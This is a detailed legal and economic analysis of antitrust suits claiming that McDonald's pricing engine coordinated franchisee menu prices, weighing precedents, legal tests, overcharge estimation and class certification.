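The McDonald's plaintiffs have a stronger argument about enforcement than the plaintiffs in the equipment case. The engine recommends one price for each item, not a range, and McDonald's records departures from those prices and can consider pricing when it reviews an owner's business. If Ellis dismissed the equipment case because nobody enforced the benchmarks, the McDonald's plaintiffs could point to these differences. Berger Montague, which wants to help lead the McDonald's suits, is already one of the two lead firms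 in the equipment case.

### The McDonald's allegations beside the other cases

| Case | Nonpublic data allegedly used | How closely users followed the advice | Result so far | McDonald's allegations in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gibson*: Las Vegas hotels | No sharing between hotels alleged | Licences required no particular rate | Appeals court upheld dismissal, 2025 | Stronger, because they include pooled sales data |
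| *Cornish-Adebiyi*: Atlantic City casino-hotels | Current room prices and occupancy | About 90% acceptance alleged; Cendyn scored overrides | Appeals court revived the case, July 2026 | Similar on data and monitoring, weaker on acceptance |
| RealPage: apartments | Signed rents, discounts, occupancy, lease terms | Reportedly 80% to 90% acceptance | Main claims survived; some defendants settled | Similar on data, but franchisees must supply it |
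| *Duffy v. Yardi*: apartments | Landlords' sensitive rental data | Less important than the decision to take part | Claims survived, 2024 | Similar on data, but weaker evidence of a choice to share it |
| *MultiPlan*: medical payments | Insurers' claims data | Insurers allegedly used it to cut payments | Claims survived, 2025; in discovery | Similar theory, but thousands of small businesses |
| Equipment rental | Rental companies' internal data | Defendants say benchmarks vary widely | Motion to dismiss argued, July 2026 | Stronger on enforcement, since each item gets one price |
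| Kalibrate: petrol | Stations' costs and sales volumes | Software allegedly discouraged undercutting | Filed June 2026 | Similar on data, slower to coordinate increases |

The clearest difference, though not a perfect one, between the claims that survived and those that failed is whether the software pooled nonpublic data. The McDonald's plaintiffs allege that the pricing engine does this and that restaurant owners know it uses other restaurants' data. Those two allegations may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

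The plaintiffs' weakest point is acceptance, since they have no US figure for how often owners charge the recommended price. A judge who followed *Duffy* would care less about this, but one who followed *Cornish-Adebiyi* would probably want some sign that owners usually do.

McDonald's has far more power to enforce its recommendations than Cendyn had. A hotel that dislikes being scored can buy different software, but an owner who falls out with McDonald's may lose the restaurant. In the Atlantic City case, monitoring supported the guests' claim because it made hotels more likely to keep to the same rates. Monitoring of McDonald's owners could support a similar claim, but it could also weaken it, because pressure from the franchisor could explain their compliance without any understanding between neighbours.

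The number of competitors also favours McDonald's. Three companies now run the five casino-hotels in the Atlantic City case, and Rainmaker allegedly coordinated prices for most of that market. An understanding among three companies is much easier to imagine than one among the owners of about 13,300 restaurants. A smaller agreement among the few owners in one town would be plausible, though.

### Which rulings the Chicago judge must follow

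The McDonald's judge must follow Supreme Court and Seventh Circuit precedents, including *Toys "R" Us*, which helps the plaintiffs, and *Marion Healthcare*, which helps McDonald's. The two hotel rulings aren't binding. The judge also doesn't have to follow the rulings from Nashville and Seattle, or even Kennelly's in the same courthouse, because trial judges don't bind one another. The settlements aren't precedents. The judge can adopt the reasoning of any of these rulings, and Kennelly's will carry some weight because he was applying the same appeals court's precedents.

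The Seventh Circuit had not ruled on pricing software by August 2026, but its two rulings in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* bind the judge. In 2010 it allowed a price-fixing case against the four largest US mobile networks to proceed. The networks had allegedly exchanged price information through a trade association, then all at once changed how they charged for texts and raised prices while costs were falling. By 2015 the plaintiffs had found an email in discovery in which a T-Mobile executive called a price increase collusive. The court still ruled for the networks, because each could have raised prices independently after seeing the others do so.

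## Which legal test applies to prices recommended by a franchisor

Plaintiffs who prove an agreement have not yet won, because Section 1 forbids only agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Courts use different tests of reasonableness for different kinds of agreement, and the choice of test may decide the McDonald's cases.

Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their effect on the market. If two franchisees agree on the price of a Big Mac, they can't argue in their defense that the price was fair or that competition from the Burger King next door kept it low. Customers who want damages must still show that they overpaid, but they don't have to prove market power, which is the ability to raise prices without losing so many sales that profits fall.

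Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiffs must first define a market and show that the agreement harmed competition in it, and many fail at this step. The defendant can then point to benefits, such as better service, and the plaintiffs can reply that the defendant could have achieved them with less harm to competition.

The quick look falls between the per se rule and the rule of reason. It applies to agreements whose harm seems obvious even though the per se rule doesn't cover them. The Supreme Court used it in 1984 to strike down limits on televised college football games. The Court required the colleges to justify the limits before it had analysed the market in detail.

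Thomas argues that the McDonald's arrangement is illegal per se and that a court needs only a quick look, according to National Law Review. The quick look may not help him much in Chicago, because in 2023 the Seventh Circuit treated it as part of the rule of reason and refused to apply it for plaintiffs who had not alleged market power.

### Advice from a franchisor as a vertical restraint

McDonald's best argument for the rule of reason is that the engine provides a franchisor's advice to its franchisees. Such advice is vertical, and over 30 years the Supreme Court stopped applying the per se rule to one kind of vertical restriction after another.

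In 1962 the television maker Sylvania was struggling, with only 1% to 2% of US sales, while RCA had as much as 60% to 70%. Sylvania decided to sell through a small group of franchised shops and let them sell its sets only from approved locations. One of these shops, Continental, fell out with Sylvania after Sylvania franchised another shop about a mile away. Continental moved some sets to an unapproved shop, lost its franchises and sued. The trial judge told the jury that such restrictions were illegal however reasonable they were, and Continental won.

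In *Continental T. V., Inc. v. GTE Sylvania Inc.* (1977), the Supreme Court overruled the precedent behind that instruction and applied the rule of reason. The restriction reduced competition between Sylvania shops, but it could also help Sylvania compete with other brands. Sylvania's market share had grown to about 5% by 1965.

Sylvania had restricted where its shops could sell, not what they charged. Twenty years later, the Court extended the rule of reason to maximum prices in a case about an Illinois petrol station. Barkat Khan leased the station from State Oil and bought its petrol for 3.25 cents a gallon less than State Oil's suggested retail price. He could charge more than the suggested price, but he had to hand the excess to State Oil, so he had no reason to.

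In *State Oil Co. v. Khan* (1997), Justice O'Connor wrote for the Court that a supplier's cap on its dealers' prices is not illegal per se. She quoted the appeals judge Richard Posner's explanation of why a supplier might want one. Dealers with little local competition may charge so much that the supplier sells less petrol, while the dealers keep the extra profit.

Like State Oil, McDonald's often wants lower prices than its franchisees do. *Khan* would give McDonald's a strong defence if the plaintiffs were complaining about the under-$3 menu or the value standard. It is less useful against claims about the large increases that the engine reportedly recommended during and after the pandemic.

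The Supreme Court's *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007) covers minimum prices. Leegin, which made Brighton belts and handbags, stopped supplying Kay's Kloset, a Texas shop, for marking down the whole Brighton line by 20%. The shop sued and won almost $4 million after the trial court tripled the damages. By five votes to four, the justices overturned the 1911 precedent behind the verdict and held that agreements on minimum resale prices also fall under the rule of reason. The majority reasoned that a guaranteed margin can encourage shops to offer better service, and that a manufacturer normally does not want to overpay its retailers.

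Even if McDonald's had pressed franchisees to accept price increases, a court would probably apply the rule of reason to each resulting agreement that was purely vertical. There might not be an agreement at all, because under a 1919 decision that *Leegin* left in place, a supplier can announce suggested prices and stop dealing with retailers that ignore them.

The service argument fits McDonald's less well than it fits Leegin. A shop that spends money on a showroom and knowledgeable staff may lose sales to a discounter that doesn't, but few customers learn about Big Macs at one McDonald's and then buy them at a cheaper one. McDonald's would need another reason for higher margins, such as helping franchisees pay to remodel their restaurants.

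The Supreme Court also said in *Leegin* that a cartel of competing retailers is still illegal per se, and that a vertical agreement on prices can be evidence of one. It advised judges to ask whether the retailers or the supplier wanted the restriction, because retailers have more to gain from high retail prices. The public evidence on this point favours McDonald's, since headquarters has been pushing franchisees to use the engine.

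### A supplier that also sells to the public

McDonald's runs about 700 restaurants itself, so the plaintiffs can argue that its agreements with franchisees are horizontal. The Seventh Circuit rejected a similar argument about airline tickets.

American Airlines sold tickets both directly and through travel agents, and it forbade the agents to advertise discounts. It cut off an Illinois agency, McTravel, for advertising them anyway. McTravel argued that American was its competitor, so the advertising ban was a horizontal agreement and illegal per se. In *Illinois Corporate Travel, Inc. v. American Airlines, Inc.*, Judge Easterbrook (1989) answered that selling directly to the public doesn't make a supplier's practice illegal per se if the practice would be lawful for a supplier with no direct sales. Direct sales give customers another seller to choose from. He thought only an agreement among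 the airlines could reduce the supply of flights.

Most other appeals courts take the same view. After the Supreme Court sent the Brighton case back, Kay's Kloset argued that Leegin was a competitor because it owned more than 100 shops. In *PSKS, Inc. v. Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc*, Judge Smith (2010) disagreed and noted that eight other circuits applied the rule of reason to suppliers that also own shops. He reasoned that if Leegin only wanted higher profit margins, it could raise its wholesale prices and keep the whole gain rather than share it with nearly 5,000 other shops. McDonald's could similarly raise the rents it charges franchisees.

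*Illinois Corporate Travel* binds the Chicago judge, but McDonald's franchisees are not much like the travel agents in that case. Easterbrook relied partly on the fact that the agents sold tickets on behalf of American Airlines. The airline set the fares and bore the loss on empty seats, whereas a franchisee bears the loss on unsold burgers and, McDonald's insists, sets the price. McDonald's can still use the part of the opinion about direct sales, because Easterbrook supported it with cases about ordinary dealers.

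### The hiring ban in McDonald's own contracts

Easterbrook also wrote the opinion that may help the plaintiffs most. Until recently, every McDonald's franchise agreement barred the franchisee from hiring anyone who worked at another McDonald's or had left one within the past six months. Leinani Deslandes and Stephanie Turner, who had worked for franchisees, alleged that the ban kept them from better-paid jobs at other McDonald's restaurants.

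Judge Jorge Alonso, in Chicago, ruled for McDonald's. He considered the ban an ancillary restraint, a restriction that helps a legitimate joint business work. Partners in a law firm, for example, may promise not to take clients for themselves, because the firm competes better if they all work for it. Courts judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason even when they are horizontal. Alonso reasoned that the ban was part of franchise agreements that led to new restaurants and more food.

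In *Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC*, Easterbrook (2023) set that ruling aside. He held that the workers had alleged a horizontal restraint, because McDonald's ran many restaurants itself and enforced the ban there too. He added that a restriction must contribute to what makes a contract useful to count as ancillary, and that merely appearing in a useful contract isn't enough.

The hiring ban might have done so. A restaurant has little reason to pay for training if another can then hire the worker away, so a temporary ban could encourage training. But workers may have paid for their own training by accepting low starting wages. In that case, the ban would only have stopped them from earning more elsewhere once trained. Easterbrook wondered why a ban meant to protect training had to stop a restaurant in North Dakota from hiring someone in North Carolina. He also asked why it lasted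 for the whole job plus six months, rather than only until the employer had recovered the cost of the training.

He sent these questions back to Alonso and said the workers didn't have to answer them in their complaint, because ancillarity is a defence. Judge Ripple added in a concurrence that McDonald's would have to prove the ban was reasonably necessary to a competitive aim of the franchise agreement.

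McDonald's appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023) that courts should judge restrictions within one franchise brand under the rule of reason, even if they are partly horizontal. It also argued that the restraint couldn't be obviously harmful, since Easterbrook had said that judging it would take "careful economic analysis".

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, but that doesn't mean it agreed with Easterbrook. By May of that year, Alonso's court was considering whether it needed more evidence to choose the test, according to Law360's *Deslandes v. McDonald's USA, LLC et al*. Berg (2026) reported in January that the parties had ended the litigation with a brief notice to the court, in *McDonald's Resolves Long-Running No-Poach Antitrust Case*. There is no reported ruling on whether the ban was ancillary.

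In its petition, McDonald's told the justices that franchise restrictions "limit destructive intrabrand competition among franchisees", meaning competition between restaurants of the same brand. This may hurt McDonald's in the pricing cases, because it is hard to reconcile with the argument that its restaurants don't compete with each other. McDonald's could answer that the petition was about hiring and quality, and didn't mention menu prices.

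### From wages to menu prices

Easterbrook's two opinions support different outcomes for McDonald's, and the 2023 one doesn't mention the 1989 one. One way to reconcile them is by what the supplier provided. American supplied the flights that the travel agents sold, whereas McDonald's didn't supply workers to its franchisees but competed with them to hire the same people.

The McDonald's case falls somewhere in between, because McDonald's supplies the brand, the recipe and usually the building, but also sells burgers itself, sometimes to the same customers as its franchisees. A judge could follow the airline case if McDonald's only gave each franchisee pricing advice, or *Deslandes* if McDonald's and its franchisees promised each other not to compete on price.

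The hiring ban was also easier to challenge because it was written into every franchise agreement, so nobody could deny that the franchisees had agreed to it. No known contract requires franchisees to charge the prices the engine recommends, and the plaintiffs must prove an agreement before a judge needs to decide whether it was ancillary.

McDonald's would find it easier to point to benefits in the pricing cases than in *Deslandes*. There, Easterbrook refused to accept more burgers for customers as a justification for lower pay for workers, because competition for labour deserves protection too. With menu prices, the same customers might be overcharged or might gain from better pricing, so a court could weigh the harm against the benefit.

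McDonald's would find it harder to show that an agreement on prices is necessary. It says that its franchisees have always set their own prices, and the chain has grown very large that way. The company would have to explain why the system now needs an agreement that it managed without for decades, while also denying that one exists.

A judge might treat parts of the arrangement differently. Pooling sales data to improve estimates of demand could well be ancillary. But those estimates don't require an engine that raises one restaurant's price to protect its neighbour's profit. And if McDonald's wanted to protect the brand from $18 Big Mac meals, it could set a maximum price, which is fairly safe under *Khan*.

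The Justice Department has signalled some support for the stricter test. According to Kelley Drye, Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official there, said the per se rule can apply when competitors share a pricing tool knowing "that their sensitive non-public data will be used to set prices for competitors". That closely matches what Thomas alleges. But Glad was speaking about pricing tools in general, and judges don't have to agree with him.

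If the plaintiffs plausibly allege a horizontal agreement, *Deslandes* suggests that the per se claim should survive a motion to dismiss. McDonald's would then have to prove its ancillary-restraint defence, and the plaintiffs would get discovery before the court decided which test applies.

### The claim over shared data

Courts judge claims like Thomas's information claim under the rule of reason. He can bring it without proving an agreement on prices, but he would still have to show harm in a market.

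The Supreme Court held an exchange of prices illegal in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969). Makers of cardboard boxes in the southeastern United States had told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. They hadn't agreed to charge the same prices. But 18 companies made about 90% of the boxes, which were much alike, and a seller who knew a competitor's price had little reason to go far below it.

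*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) concerned plasterboard makers who phoned each other to check prices. The Court said that sharing information is not illegal per se. Because sharing can make a market work better, judges must consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information shared. The Court considered exchanges of current prices the most dangerous.

Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals judge in New York, applied these ideas to pay in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). Oil companies had allegedly shared detailed salary data, some of it current or about future budgets, and kept it from their employees. She allowed the claim to proceed.

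The age and detail of the data matter because they determine how a competitor can use it. A franchisee who learned that the McDonald's across town raised the price of fries last week and lost hardly any sales could safely do the same tomorrow. A three-year-old average for the whole Midwest would be of little use.

The Justice Department's case against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors, shows how detailed an information exchange can be. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that Agri Stats took data directly from the processors' accounting systems, audited it, and required processors to supply complete data to get its reports. Agri Stats allegedly refused to sell the reports to restaurants and other meat buyers, who could have used them to bargain.

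According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the weekly reports used data that was six to 13 days old. They showed a processor how its price for a particular cut ranked against competitors' prices, and how much more it would earn by charging the national average. Marc Rysman, an economist working for the government, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price marked as low as to reduce one marked as high. He also estimated that prices fell by up to 14.7% for pork and 13.6% for turkey after processors stopped taking part.

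The pork and turkey estimates deserve some caution. Agri Stats suspended those reports in late 2019, shortly before the pandemic disrupted meat production and restaurant demand. Rysman allowed for other influences on prices, but isolating a single influence was unusually hard in that period. The trial that would have tested his work never took place. In April 2026, a judge had refused to rule for Agri Stats without a trial, according to Economic Liberties, an anti-monopoly group that criticised the settlement the following month.

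The proposed settlement, which needs the court's approval, would make Agri Stats:

- stop producing its sales reports and giving advice based on price data
- report most production, cost and labour data only as industry averages, not for individual companies or plants
- use data that is at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if it reflects production decisions
- offer most of its remaining reports to any buyer on reasonable terms.

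An independent monitor would check compliance for up to seven years.

McDonald's allegedly collects data at least as detailed as Agri Stats did, down to individual orders at each restaurant. But Agri Stats gave its clients thick reports on their competitors, while the McDonald's engine gives franchisees only recommended prices. That difference weakens any claim modelled on *Container*, in which competitors learned each other's prices directly. The plaintiffs can answer that a franchisee doesn't need to see a neighbour's records if the engine has used them to calculate how much the franchisee can charge.

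A 45-day rule would probably change little at McDonald's. The engine's guidance arrives at least three times a year, so sales from two months ago may well reflect prices that restaurants still charge. The Department of Justice recognises this problem, noting that when firms renew contracts only every six months or once a year, data several months old can still be current.

The biggest difference is in market share. According to Economic Liberties, processors that used Agri Stats accounted for more than 90% of US chicken and turkey sales and more than 80% of pork sales. McDonald's customers can usually go to Wendy's instead, but supermarkets that wanted to avoid these processors had almost no other suppliers.

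### Which meals belong in the market

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs' case would be strongest if the market were defined as McDonald's food alone. McDonald's and its franchisees sell all of that food, so market power would be easy to show.

Courts seldom accept a market limited to a single brand. In the Brighton case, Smith rejected one because customers could buy other handbags. He said a brand can be its own market only if customers are "locked in", like the owner of an expensive photocopier that takes only the manufacturer's parts. Eating at McDonald's does not lock customers in. Easterbrook made much the same point about labour in *Deslandes*, noting that people who work at McDonald's one week can work at Wendy's the next.

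The alternative is a market of all quick-service meals near a customer. Within three miles of Deslandes's home there were two franchised McDonald's and between 42 and 50 other quick-service restaurants, so the two McDonald's were about 4% of the total. Even if each sold five times as much as the average competitor, together they would have less than 20% of sales, which is too little for most courts to infer market power. An agreement between them might raise the price of a Big Mac, but a plaintiff would find it hard to show that it harmed competition in the whole market.

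Economists often define a market by asking whether a single owner of all the products in it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to other products, the market is too narrow and must include those products. This test could favor the plaintiffs in some places.

In the earlier example of two neighbouring McDonald's, a restaurant that raises its price by $1 loses 200 sales a day. The result of the test depends on how many of those customers go to the other McDonald's. The table assumes that both restaurants start at $4.00, a burger costs $3 to make, and other chains don't change their prices.

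| Customers who switch to the other McDonald's, out of 200 | Each restaurant's daily profit at $4.00 | Daily profit if both charge $4.20 | Are the two McDonald's a market by themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $216 | Yes |
| 20 | $200 | $197 | No |
| 0 | $200 | $192 | No |

With these numbers, the two restaurants pass the test if at least 34 of the 200 customers, about one in six, go to the other McDonald's. The test can therefore be met when customers are far from locked in, so a judge who relied on the economics could accept a narrower market than a judge who looked for customers with no alternative.

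The test's result also depends on the starting price. If the restaurants were already pricing jointly at $4.50, a further 5% increase would reduce each one's profit from $225 to about $220. The test would then suggest that the market is wider, but the increase would be unprofitable because the restaurants had already raised their prices as far as was profitable. So an economist would have to start from an estimate of the competitive price.

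The plaintiffs might be able to rely less on market shares if they can show directly that an agreement raised prices. In *Toys "R" Us*, the Seventh Circuit accepted direct evidence of harm even though the chain sold only about 20% of the country's toys. But that case involved an agreement among competing toy makers. For purely vertical agreements, the Supreme Court said in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) that courts must define the market first.

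Any plausible market for burgers is local, so the rule of reason is especially hard to apply in a nationwide lawsuit. When Alonso refused to certify a class in *Deslandes*, he expected to have to judge the ban's effects separately in "hundreds (or thousands)" of markets, according to MLex (2021).

Deslandes and Turner relied only on the per se rule. Judge Alonso invited them to amend their complaint to allege market power, but they declined, and the Seventh Circuit held them to that choice. The McDonald's customers can keep the rule of reason as a fallback by alleging local markets in which the chain has few competitors, but the more they rely on conditions in particular towns, the harder it will be to sue on behalf of a nationwide class.

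## Whether customers paid more and how that would be proved

Whichever legal test applies, customers can recover damages only if they paid more than they would have without the arrangement. McDonald's prices have risen since 2019, but it is hard to separate any overcharge from inflation and from the lawful effects of the pricing engine.

### Menu prices since 2019

Thomas cites a McDonald's fact sheet, *U.S. Pricing Myths vs. Facts* (2024), for the 40% rise in average menu prices. The fact sheet also gives a 29% rise in restaurant prices in general between 2019 and 2024. Consumer prices rose 21% from December 2019, as Durbin reported in *McDonald's says $18 Big Mac meal was an 'exception'*. The last two columns of the table show what five items would have cost in 2024 if their prices had risen at those rates.

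| Item (US average) | 2019 | 2024 | 2019 price plus 21% | 2019 price plus 29% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Mac | $4.39 | $5.29 | $5.31 | $5.66 |
| Quarter Pounder with Cheese | $4.49 | $5.39 | $5.43 | $5.79 |
| Medium fries | $2.29 | $3.29 | $2.77 | $2.95 |
| Big Mac meal | $7.29 | $9.29 | $8.82 | $9.40 |
| 10-piece McNuggets meal | $7.19 | $9.19 | $8.70 | $9.28 |

Only the fries rose faster than restaurant prices, and they are the only one of the eight items on the fact sheet that rose by more than the 40% average. Either the items McDonald's left out rose much faster, or the company calculated the average differently, perhaps by counting the loss of old discounts.

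A Quarter Pounder with cheese and medium fries, which make up most of Michael Thomas's usual order, cost an average of $6.78 in 2019 and $8.68 in 2024. The 2024 price was 48 cents higher than it would have been if it had risen with consumer prices, but 7 cents lower than if it had risen with restaurant prices. Whether there appears to be an overcharge can therefore depend on the benchmark.

There is less information about what has happened since. McDonald's rarely publishes national average prices, as Restaurant Business noted in *McDonald's hits back about its prices*. Restaurant prices in general rose another 7.6% between October 2024 and October 2026, from 372.5 to 400.9 on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index (*Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers*, 2025; *Consumer Price Index*, 2026). McDonald's has introduced several discounts, including a $5 meal deal in 2024 and the under-$3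 menu in 2026, so its menu prices may have risen faster than what customers paid.

### Costs, profits and timing

McDonald's attributes its price increases to higher costs. According to the fact sheet, crew pay rose about 40% and food and paper costs about 35%, for an average of about 40%. The true average must be between 35% and 40%, so McDonald's seems to have rounded it up.

Even if prices rose by the same percentage as costs, that wouldn't rule out an overcharge, because how much of a cost increase reaches customers depends on demand as well as competition. Suppose the cost of making a burger rises 40%, from $3.00 to $4.20. If demand has a constant elasticity of 4, the most profitable price for an independent restaurant also rises 40%, from $4.00 to $5.60. But in the example of two neighbouring restaurants, if demand doesn't change, the competitive price rises only 20%, to $4.80. If the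 owners began pricing jointly, they would charge $5.10, which is 30 cents more than the competitive price but still less than a 40% rise.

Thomas's complaint also cites McDonald's annual reports, which credit "strategic menu price increases" for profit growth, according to Richards. McDonald's used the same phrase about its sales in the last quarter of 2022, but Restaurant Business reported that it also credited "positive guest counts". Coordinated price increases normally drive some customers away. The rise in visits suggests that demand was growing, or that people were switching from more expensive restaurants, though visits might have risen even more at lower prices.

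Senators Elizabeth Warren, Robert Casey and Ron Wyden disputed the cost explanation in a U.S. Senate letter (2024), pointing out that McDonald's net profit margin had grown from about 26% in 2020 to 32% in 2023. But that is the parent company's margin. The parent collects a percentage of franchisees' sales, so its income rises with menu prices, while the franchisees pay most of the higher wages and food bills. The comparison also starts in the first year of the pandemic. McDonald's says the restaurants' own margins were largely the same in 2024 as in 2019.

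Prices rose while the engine was in use, but they also rose across the industry. Prices at limited-service restaurants, the official category that includes fast food, rose 7.1% in the year to October 2022, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Food Away From Home Index Rises 0.9% in October*, and 6.2% in the following year, according to CNN's *Higher menu prices drove food bills up*. The increase had slowed to 3% by the year to November 2025, according to The Fence Post's *BLS releases CPI with recent food data*. An economist would have to estimate how much McDonald's prices would have risen without the engine.

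### Estimating the overcharge

The most familiar method compares prices before and during the alleged conspiracy. Economists usually do this with a statistical regression, which estimates how much wages, ingredient costs, local incomes and other factors each contributed to the price. Suppose those factors explain a rise in the price of a Big Mac from $4.39 to $5.10. The 2024 price was $5.29, so the remaining 19 cents is a possible overcharge. If the economist has left out another factor that raised prices, such as a change in demand after the pandemic, the estimate will be too high.

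A before-and-after estimate of the overcharge will be too low if the tool was already raising prices in the earlier period. McDonald's says it has used an AI-enhanced tool for more than a decade, so prices from 2018 may already reflect its effect. There are also no prices from after the tool's use ended, because restaurants are still using it. The plaintiffs would do better to find out when each restaurant began using the tool and compare that restaurant's prices before and after that date, provided that owners started at different times.

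A second method compares owners who followed the engine's advice with owners who didn't. The engine is likely to recommend increases where demand is strong, and owners there have good reason to accept them, so a simple comparison would attribute to the engine increases that strong demand would have caused anyway. Following the same restaurants over time would reduce this bias, but only if the two groups' prices would have moved in parallel without the engine's advice.

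Competition between neighbours has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. In the two-restaurant example, suppose one owner follows a recommendation to charge $4.50 and the other ignores the engine. The second owner's best price rises from $4.00 to about $4.13, because the neighbour has become more expensive. Comparing the two prices gives an overcharge of about 37 cents, although the first restaurant's customers pay 50 cents extra. The comparison also misses the extra 13 cents or so that the second restaurant's customers pay.

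The third method compares McDonald's with similar chains that didn't use such a tool. A Bank of America analyst estimated in May 2024 that McDonald's prices had risen 20% since 2022, compared with 15% at Wendy's and 16% at Carrols, a large Burger King franchisee, according to Axios' *McDonald's: We haven't raised prices that much*. If McDonald's had matched Wendy's 15% increase, a $9.29 Big Mac meal would have cost about 39 cents less. But chains differ in their menus, costs and customers, and a comparison that starts in 2022 misses any overcharge that began in 2019. Wendy's may also have raised its own prices because McDonald's had become more expensive, which would make the overcharge look smaller. If the allegations in the Wendy's lawsuit are true, Wendy's is not a suitable chain for this comparison.

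All three methods could measure the engine's whole effect on prices, including the lawful part. At the busy junction in the earlier example, better information and joint pricing together raised the price by $1.25, but only 75 cents of that came from joint pricing.

This distinction can decide whether a class action goes ahead. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable television customers in Philadelphia relied on a damages model that combined the effects of four alleged kinds of misconduct. The trial judge had accepted only one of them as suitable for a class action. The Supreme Court rejected the class because the model didn't isolate the damages from that one. If the McDonald's plaintiffs won only on their price-fixing claim, a model that also counted the effect of better demand estimates would have the same weakness.

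### From an overcharge to damages

A customer who bought 100 burgers over several years and paid 50 cents too much for each would have been overcharged $50, or $150 after tripling. Across all US franchisees' sales in 2025, even a 1% overcharge would come to about half a billion dollars, or $1.5 billion after tripling.

Now suppose a second customer buys 100 burgers at another restaurant, where the engine recommended a cut. The customer pays $3.75 per burger instead of $4.00, saving $25. An economist who looked only at the average across both customers would find an overcharge of 12.5 cents per burger, or $25 for 200 burgers. If the court used that average, each customer would receive $12.50 before damages were tripled. The first would recover only a quarter of the actual loss, while the second would receive damages despite having saved money.

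A customer whose price fell may still have been overcharged, though. In the suburban example, owners who priced jointly with better information would cut the price by 25 cents, while competing owners would cut it by 50, so customers of the joint pricers would pay 25 cents too much. To identify the injured customers, an economist has to estimate what each restaurant would have charged without the violation, whether or not its price rose.

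Many regular customers have bought different items at several McDonald's over the years. If overcharges were common, these customers probably paid an inflated price at least once, though someone who bought only one ice cream may not have.

### Why a judge refused a class in *Deslandes*

The Chicago court has already refused to let one nationwide class sue McDonald's, in the case over the hiring ban. Leinani Deslandes and Stephanie Turner wanted to represent everyone who worked at a US McDonald's between June 2013 and July 2018. In a class action for damages, the questions that can be answered for everyone with the same evidence must outweigh those that need separate answers.

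*Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification and Memorandum of Law in Support* (2021) relied on the economist Hal Singer, who compared workers' pay during and after the ban and found that the ban had reduced pay for all or nearly all of them. Scott+Scott, which now wants to help lead the pricing cases, was one of the three law firms that asked to represent the class.

In July 2021, Judge Jorge Alonso of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to certify the class in *Deslandes v. McDonald's USA, LLC*, without deciding whether Singer was right. He held that the rule of reason applied, so the workers would have to show harm in each local labour market. Singer himself had calculated that only 8% of employees travelled ten miles or more to work. Alonso concluded that McDonald's faced so much competition for staff in some of these markets that the no-hire ban would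 have had no effect. In Kearney, Nebraska, for instance, company-owned restaurants sought permission to raise starting pay above $9 an hour because many local employers were paying $10.

He also found the proposed class too broad, because the ban could not have affected people in their first few weeks of work, and more than 11% of new hires left within a month. He questioned whether the lawyers had put the workers first. They had given up the rule-of-reason claim while seeking a nationwide class with estimated damages of $2.74 billion, and he thought the lawyers might hope to collect a third of that.

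A judge in southern Illinois refused to certify a class in a similar case against the sandwich chain Jimmy John's, according to Cornerstone Research's *No-Poach Clauses in QSR Litigation*. Cornerstone supported the defence's economist, Justin McCrary, in both that case and *Deslandes*. In *Deslandes*, he argued that the alleged conspiracy made no sense for McDonald's because restaurants with fewer workers would sell less food, much as they would if they raised menu prices.

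### Whether menu prices vary too much for one class

The appeals court's 2023 decision to revive the workers' per se claim weakens Alonso's ruling as a guide to the pricing cases. Under the per se rule, customers wouldn't have to prove harm to competition in every local market, only that they paid too much. But Alonso doubted in a footnote that workers could prove even their own injuries with common evidence. He cited a 1978 decision on school bus price fixing, in which the court said that each buyer's market would have to be examined separately.

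Local conditions matter just as much for burgers. In the two-restaurant example, the overcharge ranged from nothing to 50 cents, depending on how many customers would switch to the other McDonald's.

The customers have some advantages over the workers. One engine recommends prices to nearly every restaurant, so an economist could apply one formula to McDonald's records of recommendations, prices and sales to calculate each restaurant's overcharge. The customers could therefore rely on common evidence even though the overcharges would differ. In *Kleen Products v. International Paper* (2016), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the certification of a nationwide class of cardboard packaging buyers who had negotiated their own prices, because they had common evidence that the alleged conspiracy affected prices generally.

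Customers who paid no overcharge would still be a problem. That court allows a class to include some people who turn out to be unharmed, but it rejects a class with a great many members who could not have been harmed. Thomas's proposed class includes people who bought only ice cream during a summer when ice cream was exempt from price increases, and people whose local restaurants all have the same owner.

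A narrower class might work better. Alonso thought workers in one labour market, such as Chicago's central business district, could probably have proved harm with common evidence, but the workers hadn't asked for smaller classes. Thomas could limit his class to restaurants with a differently owned McDonald's nearby, and to items for which a common model shows an overcharge. He would represent fewer people and seek less money, but have a better chance of proving that they all overpaid.

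If the court refuses to certify any class, customers can still sue individually, because a proposed class action pauses the filing deadline for its members, but few would sue for $150.

### Buying from a franchisee instead of McDonald's

Most customers have bought their burgers only from franchisees, not from McDonald's itself, which could matter under *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977). In that case, Illinois and about 700 local governments accused concrete-block makers of fixing prices. The makers had sold the blocks to masonry contractors, who worked for the general contractors on public buildings. The Supreme Court held that only direct purchasers can normally claim damages for an overcharge under federal antitrust law. Otherwise, courts would have to trace how much of the overcharge each middleman had passed on, and the makers might have to pay twice.

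The rule doesn't block customers of the roughly 700 company-owned restaurants, because they bought directly from McDonald's. For customers of franchised restaurants, the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Paper Systems v. Nippon Paper* (2002) is very helpful because it gives the right to sue to the first buyer outside the conspiracy. If the franchisee joined the conspiracy, that buyer is the customer. Some other appeals courts also require customers to sue a middleman who joined the conspiracy, but the Seventh Circuit's reasoning suggests that Thomas doesn't have to sue any franchisees.

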